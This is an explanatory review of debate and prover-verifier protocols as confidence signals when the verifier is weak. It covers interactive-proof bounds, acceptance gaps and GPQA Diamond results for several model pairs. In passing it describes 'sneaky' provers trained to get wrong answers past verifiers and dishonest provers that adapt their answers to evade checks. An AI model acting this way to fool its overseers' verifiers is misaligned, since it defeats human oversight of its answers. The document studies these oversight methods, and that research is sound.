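# Reliability of debate and prover-verifier verdicts as confidence signals when the verifier is weak

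## What are debate and prover-verifier protocols, and what confidence signal do they give?

Debate and prover-verifier protocols are ways to check answers that the checker could not easily have found alone. One AI model, the prover, gives an answer and argues for it. A second model or a person, the verifier, examines the argument and accepts or rejects the answer. Debate researchers usually call them the "debater" and the "judge". The verifier is usually less capable than the prover. A verifier is weak if it could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones on the task by itself.

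People who run a debate or prover-verifier protocol would like to use the verdict to judge how likely the answer is to be right. How well this works depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, how often it rejects right ones, and how often the prover is right to begin with.

### Provers, verifiers and judges

The roles of prover and verifier come from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defined an interactive proof as an exchange of messages between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier with limited time (polynomial in the length of the statement), which may toss coins in secret. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the statement. The exchange must meet two conditions. The first, now called completeness, is that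 if the statement is true, a prover who follows the rules must get the verifier to accept with very high probability. The second, soundness, is that if the statement is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept, except with very small probability. Soundness is a demanding condition because it covers provers who cheat in ways nobody has thought of.

Suppose a sommelier claims that two unlabelled bottles hold different wines, but her host cannot taste any difference. The host secretly tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours her a glass from it, and asks which bottle it came from. If the wines differ, she names the right bottle every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, and she would guess right ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. Repeated right answers therefore convince the host that the wines differ, even though he still cannot taste the difference,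 and he has to trust only his own coin, not the sommelier. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar protocol for a question in number theory. They had already stressed in an earlier extended abstract, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, that the recipient of such a proof must actively ask questions.

The definition treats true and false statements differently, which matters for AI systems too. The prover does not have to prove that a false statement is false, so a rejection means only that the prover did not convince the verifier. For example, a sommelier with a cold would fail to show that two wines differ, even if they were quite different.

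*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The paper gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and a judge who hears only that cannot know whether a better destination exists. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that the two opponents thought decisive, not a full list of considerations about Alaska and Bali. If both play well, the outcome of that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

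Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. They say that whether this holds in a given setting has to be tested empirically. They meant the verdict mainly as a training reward. Once the agents have learned to win by being honest, one can use their opening answers and skip the debate. Treating the verdict on a particular answer as a sign that the answer is right is a different use of the procedure, and it needs separate evidence.

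Experimenters usually fix the sides in advance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposing answers to a question about a story that the models could read and the judge could not. After a set number of rounds, the judge picked an answer. In a variant called interactive debate, the judge could also comment or ask questions after each round.

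In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge may question it, but nobody argues against that answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used consultancy as a baseline for debate, with an expert who argued for the correct answer only half the time. Khan and colleagues kept the same balance by running every consultancy twice, once for each answer. The experimenters chose this even split, and it makes the judge's task hard, because a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that debate may look good partly because consultancy, run this way, is a weak baseline. Its experiments also include open versions, where the model chooses which answer to defend.

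Open consultancy is closer to ordinary life. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. The model picks its own answer, so the chance that it is defending a right one is its accuracy on that sort of question, which may be far from a half.

The prover-verifier game applies the idea of interactive proofs to machine learning. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks together on yes/no questions. The training rewards the verifier for correct answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", regardless of the true answer. The two therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no. In one illustration, the question is whether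 a picture contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier looks only at that spot. If there is no plus sign, the prover sends the most plausible-looking patch it can find, and a good verifier rejects it.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. Their prover writes a solution in one of two roles. A "helpful" prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince a smaller verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earns it for incorrect solutions that do so. They ask for a verifier that accepts most of the helpful prover's correct solutions and few of the incorrect ones that a limited amount of adversarial effort produces, and they do not expect perfect completeness or soundness from such models.

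In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) use a prover-verifier dialogue between two off-the-shelf language models, without training either for the task. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and gives three to five sub-claims that can be checked separately. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the sub-claim it finds least convincing. After a challenge, the prover defends the sub-claim or changes its answer. The exchange continues until the verifier decides or the rounds run out, which counts as a rejection. Sedoc and colleagues treat an answer as high-confidence only if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it during the exchange. They reason that a prover that changes its answer under questioning was probably unsure to begin with. They also acknowledge that the guarantees of interactive proofs do not carry over when the prover can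 hallucinate and the verifier can miss errors. The reliability of the verdict therefore has to be measured.

### Verdicts, stated probabilities and agreement

These setups produce signals of different kinds, and it helps to keep them apart.

A verdict is a single bit, accept or reject. In a debate between two fixed answers, the judge must choose a winner, so the verdict alone can't show whether the judge was unsure.

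A judge can also state a probability. Khan and colleagues collected confidence ratings from their human judges and measured accuracy after discarding judgements below various confidence levels. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares how confident people were in their judgements of COVID-19 claims after a debate and after a consultancy. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier gives a score between 0 and 1, but that score need not be a probability. They trained the verifier mostly to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same question, and it can do this even if the share of solutions scored 0.8 that are correct is far from 80%.

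Agreement between answers is a different confidence signal because it needs no verifier. One can sample eight answers from the same model and trust the answer if all eight match, which is called self-consistency, though the samples can easily share a misconception. In multi-agent debate, three copies of a model can read each other's answers and revise them over two rounds, and one trusts whatever they converge on. Despite its name, this method has no judge, and no copy has to defend a fixed side. Sedoc and colleagues use both methods as comparisons and call such signals indirect proxies for correctness at best.

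To turn a stated probability into a verdict, one only needs to choose a cutoff and accept every answer above it. Turning "accepted" into "84% likely to be right" requires data on how often accepted answers are right.

### Measuring what a verdict is worth

Any of these signals is naturally suited to selective prediction, which means reporting some answers and withholding the rest. Sedoc and colleagues argue that a system that is right on 90% of questions but cannot identify which ones is far less useful than a system that answers 60% of them with near-certainty and abstains on the others. The unanswered questions can go to a stronger model, a longer computation or a human expert.

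Suppose a prover answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The verifier accepts 70% of the correct answers (its true-acceptance rate, $t = 0.7$) and 20% of the wrong ones (its false-acceptance rate, $f = 0.2$). It therefore accepts 42 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, and these 50 get the high-confidence mark. Coverage is the share of all questions whose answers get this mark, here 50%. Precision is the share of high-confidence answers that are correct, here 42 out of 50, or 84%. Of the other 50 answers, 18 are correct, or 36%. The acceptance gap is accuracy on the accepted answers minus accuracy on the rest, here 48 percentage points.

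In general, if $\pi$ is the share of the prover's answers that are correct,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The numerator counts the right answers the verifier accepts, and the denominator adds the wrong answers it accepts. If the same verifier, with the same $t$ and $f$, judges 100 harder questions of which the prover gets only 20 right, it accepts 14 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and precision falls to 47%.

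| 100 questions | 60 correct, t = 0.7, f = 0.2 | 20 correct, t = 0.7, f = 0.2 | 60 correct, t = f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 42 | 14 | 30 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Coverage | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Precision | 84% | 47% | 60% |
| Accuracy on the others | 36% | 9% | 60% |
| Acceptance gap | 48 points | 38 points | 0 points |

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$, which is 3.5 for this verifier. Odds of 60 to 40 become 5.25 to 1, and odds of 20 to 80 become 0.875 to 1. To reach 90% precision, the prover would have to be right on about 72% of questions before verification.

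The right-hand column shows a verifier with $t = f$. It accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so its verdict carries no information. Accepted answers are right 60% of the time, the same as rejected answers. This can be hard to see from precision alone. If the prover is right on 95% of questions, a verifier that decides by coin toss will have a precision of about 95%, but its acceptance gap will be about zero.

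The sign of the gap depends only on the two acceptance rates. Write $c = \pi t + (1-\pi)f$ for coverage. Accuracy on the answers that the verifier did not accept is $\pi(1-t)/(1-c)$, and subtracting this from precision gives

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(t-f)}{c(1-c)}.$$

As long as the prover gets some questions right and some wrong, and the verifier accepts some answers but not all, every factor except $t-f$ is positive, so the gap is positive exactly when $t$ exceeds $f$. The size of the gap also depends on $\pi$, so the table shows 48 points in one column and 38 in another for the same verifier.

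When the prover may revise its answers, the gap depends on which answers are scored. The algebra assumes that both groups are scored on the prover's initial answers, which Zhang and colleagues also use to compute their acceptance rates. Suppose instead that someone scores the final answers, and that in the 60-correct case the prover repairs 28 of the 32 wrong answers the verifier did not accept. The "other" group now has 46 right answers out of 50, or 92%, and the gap is minus 8 points, although $t$ is still 0.7 and $f$ is still 0.2. This negative gap reflects successful repairs rather than a bad verifier.

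Completeness corresponds to $t$ near 1, and soundness to $f$ near 0. Anil and colleagues make the same link using recall (another name for $t$) and precision. But soundness covers every possible prover and every false claim, whereas a measured $f$ is an average over the wrong answers that one prover defended. A more persuasive prover could have a different $f$ with the same verifier. Measuring $t$, $f$ or the gap also requires a set of questions with known answers.

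Two more terms apply mainly to stated probabilities. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy, so if a judge is well calibrated, answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A judge can have either without the other. If 60% of the answers in a set are right, a judge that gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A judge that gives 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly, but it is badly calibrated because the answers it gives 95% are never right.

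A bare verdict discriminates whenever $t$ and $f$ differ, but it has no calibration until someone attaches a number to it, normally the precision measured on some test set. Someone who measures 84% on the first set above and quotes it for accepted answers on the second will be overconfident by 37 points, even if the verifier's two acceptance rates stay the same. Those rates may also change on harder questions.

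## What must a weak verifier be able to do for its verdict to mean anything?

A weak verifier cannot reliably tell right answers from wrong ones by itself, so it needs another way to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. In an interactive proof, it checks small steps of the argument instead of judging the whole claim. This works if the verifier can check a single step correctly and a false claim has a known chance of failing such a check, whatever the prover says.

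### Checking a schedule one requirement at a time

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a language model that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser writes down all $J$ requirements. Each session must fit the recorded availability of its speakers and room, and sessions that share a speaker or room must not overlap. She then draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose she draws the requirement that Lee's two sessions do not overlap, and finds that his keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 but his panel starts at 10:15. The check fails no matter how the model argues.

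A schedule with a conflict violates at least one requirement, so each draw exposes it with probability at least $1/J$. The organiser only has to compare times, and doesn't have to trust the model or understand how it built the schedule.

A single pass is weak evidence, though. A schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, with one availability check per session and two checks for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. A schedule with one conflict passes a random check 99% of the time. Even an organiser who never made a mistake would need 299 passed draws to bring the chance of accepting it below 5%, while checking every requirement once would take only 100 checks. Random checking needs far fewer draws when a false claim breaks many requirements. If a quarter of them were violated, 11 draws would be enough.

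### When the verifier or the prover makes mistakes

In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. An organiser may misread a time, and a model may cite the wrong record for a session that has no conflict. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe each round with three numbers:

- $q$ is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check. For the schedule, $q = 1 - 1/J$.
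- $c$ is a lower bound on the chance that the verifier executes the check correctly.
- $a$ is a lower bound on the chance that an honest prover answers adequately, meaning truthfully and with enough detail to pass the check.

Take a false claim first. It is certain to fail only when the verifier executes the check correctly and the correct check exposes the error. This happens with probability at least $c(1-q)$, so the claim passes with probability at most $1 - c(1-q)$. The bound assumes the worst about botched checks, namely that a false claim passes all of them. If the verifier accepts only after $n$ passed checks and rejects at the first failure, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most

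$$R_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - c_i(1-q)\bigr).$$

A true claim passes a round if the prover answers adequately and the verifier executes the check correctly, which has probability at least $ac$. The chance of accepting a true claim is therefore at least

$$C_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} a_i c_i.$$

The bounds for each round can be multiplied even if the rounds are not independent, because each bound has to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds. The execution bound $c$ appears in both formulas, so a careless verifier accepts more false claims and rejects more true ones. The prover's reliability $a$ matters only for true claims. The bound $R_n$ holds for any prover, including a dishonest one that adapts its answers to the questions.

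Zhang and colleagues also prove what they call anytime-valid soundness, which lets the verifier decide during the review when to stop. She keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/(1-c(1-q))$, and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review. She accepts once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest false-acceptance rate she will tolerate.

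The score behaves like the money of a gambler who cannot borrow and who bets on each check passing. If the claim is false, his bets are fair at best, so if he starts with £1, he has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20, however he decides when to quit. With $\delta = 0.05$, the verifier therefore accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time, though the score itself is not the probability that the claim is true. The 5% limit holds even if she looks at the score after every round and chooses her next question based on the last answer. A test designed for a fixed number of checks would lose its guarantee if she did this.

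If the verifier follows up only on entries that look suspicious, she cannot bound how often a false schedule passes. Zhang and colleagues therefore reserve a fixed share of rounds for random draws and give the follow-up questions no credit of their own.

### How many rounds are enough?

Both $R_n$ and $C_n$ fall as the review gets longer, because more checks make it harder for a false claim to survive but also give a true claim more chances to fail by accident. The target for false acceptance therefore sets a minimum length, and the target for true acceptance a maximum. Zhang and colleagues call the lengths that meet both targets the effective region.

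In the worked example, the verifier may accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. The example sets $q = 0.20$ and $a = 1$. The execution bound $c$ starts at 0.985 and drops by 0.001 each round as the verifier tires. The table compares this verifier with one whose $c$ is always 0.85.

| Rounds | False acceptance, c from 0.985 | True acceptance, c from 0.985 | False acceptance, c = 0.85 | True acceptance, c = 0.85 |
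|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 21.2% | at least 98.5% | at most 32.0% | at least 85.0% |
| 2 | at most 4.5% | at least 96.9% | at most 10.2% | at least 72.3% |
| 3 | at most 1.0% | at least 95.3% | at most 3.3% | at least 61.4% |
| 11 | below 0.01% | at least 80.1% | below 0.01% | at least 16.7% |
| 12 | below 0.01% | at least 78.0% | below 0.01% | at least 14.2% |

For the first verifier, the effective region runs from 2 to 11 rounds. Any number of rounds in that region guarantees a true-acceptance rate of at least 0.8 and a false-acceptance rate of at most 0.1, so acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is right by at least 8. If the prover is right half the time, at least about 89% of accepted answers are right.

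The second verifier needs at least three rounds to meet the target for false acceptance, but the target for true acceptance allows only one, so the effective region is empty. A better check would not help, because even with $q = 0$, one round leaves false acceptance at up to 15% and two rounds put true acceptance too low. With $q = 0.20$ and a constant $c$, $c$ would have to reach about 0.894 before any length worked, and at that value only two rounds would work.

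This result depends partly on the rule that a single failed check ends the review. Suppose the second verifier instead ran four checks and accepted if at least three passed. If the same per-round bounds still held after a failed check, false acceptance would be just under 10% and true acceptance at least 89%, which meets both targets. Extra rounds can therefore average out occasional slips, such as misreading a time. They help much less if the verifier lacks the knowledge to carry out the check, because it is likely to repeat its mistake, while the calculation requires $c$ to hold even after earlier mistakes.

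No counting rule helps when $1 - c(1-q)$ is at least as large as $ac$. The bounds then allow false claims to pass checks as often as true ones, so more rounds can't separate them. With $q = 0.20$ and $a = 1$, this happens when $c$ is about 0.56 or lower.

The effective region is only a sufficient condition for a review to meet its error targets. Zhang and colleagues note that a review outside the region may still meet them in practice, though the bounds can't show that it does.

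The schedule review fails even with a fairly competent verifier. With $c = 0.9$ and a 5% limit on false acceptance, the organiser needs a schedule to pass 332 rounds if every round is a random draw, or 1,663 if only one in five is. If she has time for only 20 rounds, she can't reach the threshold and will reject every schedule. With many more rounds, a correct schedule would almost certainly fail one of them through her own error. The difficulty comes from the task, because one random draw out of 100 reveals so little.

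### Small checks against one large check

A verifier could avoid long reviews by checking the whole claim at once. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches on the claim that $AB = C$, where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are 20-by-20 matrices. The verifier can multiply $A$ and $B$ directly and compare the result with $C$. This check is exact, so $q = 0$. But it is long, and they assume a person carries it out correctly with probability 0.938. The false-acceptance bound is then $1 - 0.938$, or about 0.062, which is above their target of 0.05.

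Freivalds' check, a randomised test from 1977, lets a verifier test a prover's claim that the matrix product $AB$ equals $C$. The verifier picks a random vector $t$ of zeros and ones and asks the prover for $Bt$, $A(Bt)$ and $Ct$. It then uses an exact-arithmetic tool to check the prover's calculations and compare $A(Bt)$ with $Ct$, which must match if $AB = C$. If $AB$ and $C$ differ in some entry, say in column $k$, changing only the $k$-th entry of $t$ from 0 to 1 changes the difference between $A(Bt)$ and $Ct$. At most one of those two values can make the results match, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2.

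One such check is far weaker than multiplying the matrices, but it is easier to execute. Zhang and colleagues assume that $c$ is about 0.99 for each check and set $a$ to 0.99. With five checks, the false-acceptance bound falls to about 0.033 and the true-acceptance bound is 0.911, just above the target of 0.90. Four checks would miss the false-acceptance target and six would miss the true-acceptance target, so five is the only length in the effective region.

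A single error in the direct check can let a false claim through, whereas errors in the smaller checks have to coincide. But if the verifier has a fixed amount of effort, splitting it over more rounds leaves less for each check and can lower $c$. In Zhang and colleagues' illustrative model, giving the verifier nine times as much effort raises the longest qualifying review from four rounds to ten, but the shortest stays at two.

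The matrix example is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody measured how often people make these errors. Zhang and colleagues assign each procedure a "cognitive load" and calculate $c$ from it. When they halve the assumed load of the direct multiplication, its false-acceptance bound drops to 0.034 and it meets both targets. So whether small checks are better depends on how much easier they actually are for the person doing them.

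### What formal debate theory assumes about its judge

Formal work on debate also reduces a large claim to a small check, but the human has a different role. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a model that learns to write long legal contracts. Having experts read every contract in full would cost too much. Their theory treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to any question. A contract counts as correct if a very long step-by-step review would approve it, consulting the oracle wherever human judgment is needed.

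In the debate, one model writes out the steps of this review and the other may dispute one of them. The verifier asks the human about only the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the contract. The debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. After training, no human takes part, and the user trusts the first model's output unless the second points out a flaw.

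The number of judgments a verifier needs can be fixed and still be very large. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, reproduce the version of this protocol for human judgments that vary from one occasion to the next. The verifier samples many judgments of the disputed step and compares their average with the debater's claim. The number of samples is $192d^2 \log 100$, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up and $K$ measures how strongly errors in single steps can affect the final result. With $K = 1$, this is more than ten million judgments of one step. That is fine for a proof about how the required work grows, but nobody could run the protocol as written with human judges.

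The protocol also treats repeated judgments as independent. Averaging them then removes random variation, but not a mistake that most people share. The theory doesn't count a shared mistake as an error, because human judgments define what is correct. Zhang and colleagues say this is the main difference from their own model, in which the records determine whether a schedule has a conflict and the organiser may misread them. Someone who wants to know how likely an answer to a physics question is to be right needs a theory like theirs, since whether the answer is right does not depend on what the judge thinks.

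More recent theory allows for some wrong judgments by restricting the arguments. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) construct single-prover proofs for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The verifier can then spot-check a few answers, because a false result requires many of them to be wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that some tasks could be made robust in this way by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

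*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that is true if most published papers on a topic support it. Suppose one debater, Alice, says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them really support it, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who checks one of her cited papers at random has at least a one in four chance of catching a lie. If she had instead cited 50 papers out of 99, a single false one could change the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The paper's protocol makes Alice lose if her argument is this fragile.

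When an argument has several layers, these chances multiply. With a one in four chance at each of three layers, the overall chance is one in 64, so the debate has to run many times. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment purely as a black box can do fundamentally better.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) imposes a similar stability condition. In its example, a dispute about a large software change narrows until the judge only has to check which version of a library is in use. The protocol rejects a correct argument if the prover cannot find a stable way to break it down, because the protocol has no way to distinguish such an argument from a false one.

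In all of these protocols, the judge must still answer the last small question correctly, or at least do so often enough. Holland and colleagues add that computing power isn't a judge's only limit, since the way a debater frames true evidence can change how a person interprets it.

### What does not carry over to language models

For the schedule and the matrices, $q$ follows from the structure of the task. For a graduate-level chemistry question, nobody has a comparable list of checks that every wrong answer would fail at least one of. In Sedoc and colleagues' protocol, the verifier challenges the sub-claim it finds least convincing, which may not contain the error, and it can also accept an answer without challenging anything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these dialogues use neither prescribed checks nor the threshold rule, so their theorems don't apply to the verdicts.

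The execution bound $c$ is even harder to justify because it must hold after every possible conversation and against every prover, including one that gives accurate answers in a confusing form. An average success rate from a test does not establish such a bound. Zhang and colleagues say it is untested whether people can reliably perform the proposed checks, and their experiments with pairs of language models do not measure human error rates.

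An earlier version of the theory made verification look easier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025) casts the user as an "Effective Verifier". Sedoc and colleagues summarise this as a verifier who can confirm valid responses and identify errors within $T$ rounds, before fatigue sets in. A false claim then survives with probability at most $q^T$, and a true claim succeeds with probability at least $1 - p^T$, where $p$ is the chance that the verifier issues another challenge in a given round. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.2, ten rounds limit the probability of each kind of error to about one in ten million.

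Zhang and colleagues now describe that verifier as idealised and note that the earlier guarantees also depended on the rounds being independent. In the newer model, ten rounds with $c = 0.85$ guarantee only about a 20% chance that the verifier accepts a true claim.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, one verifier's verdicts were close to chance. Sedoc and colleagues infer that the verifier knew too little and that its effective region was empty. Zhang and colleagues are more cautious. They say that a low $c$ or a high $q$ could explain the result, but that we can't determine either from the verdicts alone.

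## How well does acceptance pick out right answers when the verifier can follow the argument?

The verifier that did no better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam was much more useful on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions (93 in chemistry, 86 in physics and 19 in biology). The question writers meant them to be hard for non-experts even with web access. The benchmark has an answer key, so one can count the right and wrong answers a verifier accepts.

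### How a dialogue runs

In Sedoc and colleagues' main experiment, the prover is Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the verifier is the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The prover picks one of four options and adds a short paragraph connecting its sub-claims. The verifier reads this text, but not the prover's private reasoning, and then accepts, rejects or challenges. If it is still challenging on its twelfth turn, the attempt counts as a rejection.

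An answer gets the high-confidence mark only if it is accepted unchanged. In some runs, the protocol restarts after a failed attempt and gives the prover a summary of what went wrong. It stops once an answer is accepted unchanged. If six attempts fail, it returns the majority answer without the mark.

One question was about designing a quick test for a retrovirus during an outbreak. Sonnet chose the option that starts with cDNA sequencing, which copies the virus's RNA into DNA and reads the copy. One of its sub-claims was that RNA must be copied this way before it can be sequenced. Haiku objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. Sonnet conceded the point but replied that copying is the standard, validated method for clinical kits. Haiku accepted, and the answer was right. The answer was also labelled unchanged, although Sonnet had dropped part of its argument, because the label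 depends only on the chosen option.

Sedoc and colleagues assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer, so these results don't cover provers that set out to deceive.

### Results for three pairs of models

Zhang and colleagues later reanalysed the run records for three pairs of models, each with one attempt per question. The table's last two columns group questions by whether the prover's first answer was right.

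| Prover and verifier | Precision | Accuracy on the others | Acceptance gap in points (95% interval) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 93.5% of 108 | 51.1% of 90 | +42.4 (31.0 to 53.5) | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 97.6% of 85 | 62.8% of 113 | +34.8 (25.5 to 44.3) | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 97.3% of 112 | 90.7% of 86 | +6.6 (−0.1 to 13.7) | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 |

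Acceptance is clearly informative for the first two pairs. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only 4% of wrong answers, but it also did not accept 70 right ones. The table can't show which verifier is better, because each row also has a different prover.

The Gemini pair has almost the same precision as the GPT pair, but its verifier contributed much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first answer was right on 190 of 198 questions, so accepting everything would have given 96% precision. Flash-Lite raised this to 97.3% by withholding 86 answers, of which 81 were right. It accepted three of the eight wrong answers, and with so few wrong answers, the 95% interval for its false-acceptance rate runs from about 14% to 69%. Its true-acceptance rate of 57% lies inside that range,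 so these data can't rule out that its verdicts were uninformative.

A stronger prover may also be harder to check, since *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers have more trouble spotting the errors of stronger models. GPQA Diamond is now a poor benchmark for studying this because the best models make so few errors on it. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) page lists top scores of about 95%, or around ten wrong answers, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

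The challenges did not improve the answers overall. Sonnet went from 151 right answers before the dialogues to 147 after them, Gemini from 190 to 187, and GPT-5.4 from 153 to 154. The gaps in the table are based on the final answers. Scoring the first answers instead gives gaps of about 38, 36 and 3 points. Gemini's gap shrinks by half because some of its withheld answers were right until it changed them.

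### Stricter prompts, stronger verifiers and a single model in both roles

Sedoc and colleagues' paper gives two incompatible results for Sonnet and Haiku with the standard prompt. The main results show 84.2% precision at 77% coverage (24 wrong answers among 152 accepted), while an appendix shows 93.5% precision at 54.5% coverage (7 wrong among 108). The paper doesn't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis, by the same three researchers, matches the appendix, so those figures have better support. Several conclusions about how to set up the protocol depend on which figures one uses.

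| Setup with Sonnet as prover | Main results: coverage, precision, gap | Appendix: coverage, precision, gap |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, standard prompt | 77%, 84.2%, +32.0 | 54.5%, 93.5%, +42.4 |
| Haiku, at least one challenge before accepting | 65%, 89.9%, +29.1 | 51.0%, 91.1%, +30.3 |
| Sonnet in both roles, in one response | 63%, 83.9%, +13.6 | 59.6%, 83.1%, +18.1 |
| "Self-play" | not listed | 63.1%, 94.4%, +38.2 |

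The stricter prompt in the second row warns the verifier that the questions are harder than PhD qualifying exams and tells it to challenge by default. The stricter prompt raises precision by almost six points and lowers coverage by twelve in the main results, but it lowers both in the appendix. The appendix's precision intervals overlap heavily (87% to 97% for the standard prompt and 84% to 95% for the stricter one), so the prompt's effect on precision is unclear.

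In the third row, Sonnet writes both sides of the dialogue in a single response. Without an instruction to challenge at least once, it always accepted its own answer. Sedoc and colleagues note that with this instruction its precision was still 84%, about the same as with Haiku. They conclude that breaking an argument into sub-claims helps even without a separate verifier, and that separation mainly widens the gap. But this conclusion relies on the 84.2% figure for Haiku. If Haiku's precision was 93.5%, putting the verifier in a separate conversation is associated with a gain of about ten points.

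Even then, the verifier may not need to be a different model. The appendix's "self-play" run, apparently two separate conversations with the same model, had 94.4% precision at higher coverage than Haiku. This suggests that a model judges its own argument poorly while writing it, and much better when it reads it afresh. The main results don't include this run, and nobody has tested the explanation directly.

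The evidence on stronger verifiers is also confounded by another change. When GPT-5.5-pro replaced Flash-Lite as Gemini's verifier, precision stayed at 97.3%, coverage rose from 57% to 75%, and the gap grew from 6.6 to 17.3 points. Sedoc and colleagues credit the stronger verifier's longer questioning, which averaged 14.3 rounds instead of 1.9. But this run also allowed up to six attempts per question and used about 29 model calls instead of four.

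GPT-5.5-pro withheld 10 of 14 wrong final answers and Flash-Lite withheld 8 of 11, so the counts don't show that GPT-5.5-pro caught a larger share of errors. The gap grew because the new setup accepted 78% of right final answers, up from 58%. Retries alone could produce that increase, since they give a right answer several chances to pass.

Retries also give wrong answers more chances to be accepted. An appendix run with retries accepted 158 answers, 50 more than the standard run of Sonnet and Haiku, but wrong answers among them rose from 7 to 18. Being accepted unchanged is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right after several attempts than after one, and a precision measured without retries does not apply to a system that uses them.

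### Is acceptance better than agreement between samples?

Self-consistency is a simpler signal. With Sonnet, trusting only the answers on which all eight samples agreed gave 91.5% precision at 72% coverage and a gap of 29 points. Haiku with the stricter prompt had almost the same gap, but lower precision and coverage. Haiku with the standard prompt had two points more precision, according to the appendix figures, but self-consistency marked 34 more answers as high-confidence, including 29 more right ones. The standard dialogue's main advantage is that it takes about three calls instead of eight, some of them to a smaller model.

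Multi-agent debate was less selective. Three copies of Sonnet reached a consensus on 189 of the 198 questions, and the consensus was right 85.7% of the time. When they failed to agree, they were usually wrong, but this happened on only nine questions.

Reflexion, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer, did no better as a filter. Sedoc and colleagues treated an answer as high-confidence if it stayed the same throughout. This covered 93% of questions, with 82.6% precision and a gap of 4 points (95% interval −18 to +29). They conclude that acceptance is useful because the answer has survived a challenge, not because samples agree. Their results for self-consistency contradict this. Reflexion as they ran it checks whether two attempts agree, and Sonnet often gives the same wrong answer twice. Requiring eight samples to agree is a much stricter test.

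The two signals do catch different errors. Sedoc and colleagues compared unanimous agreement with acceptance by Haiku, using the run with the stricter prompt.

| Signal | Questions | Majority answer correct | Prover's final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples agree, verifier accepts | 107 | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Samples agree, verifier does not accept | 35 | 77.1% | 62.9% |
| Samples disagree, verifier accepts | 22 | 72.7% | 59.1% |
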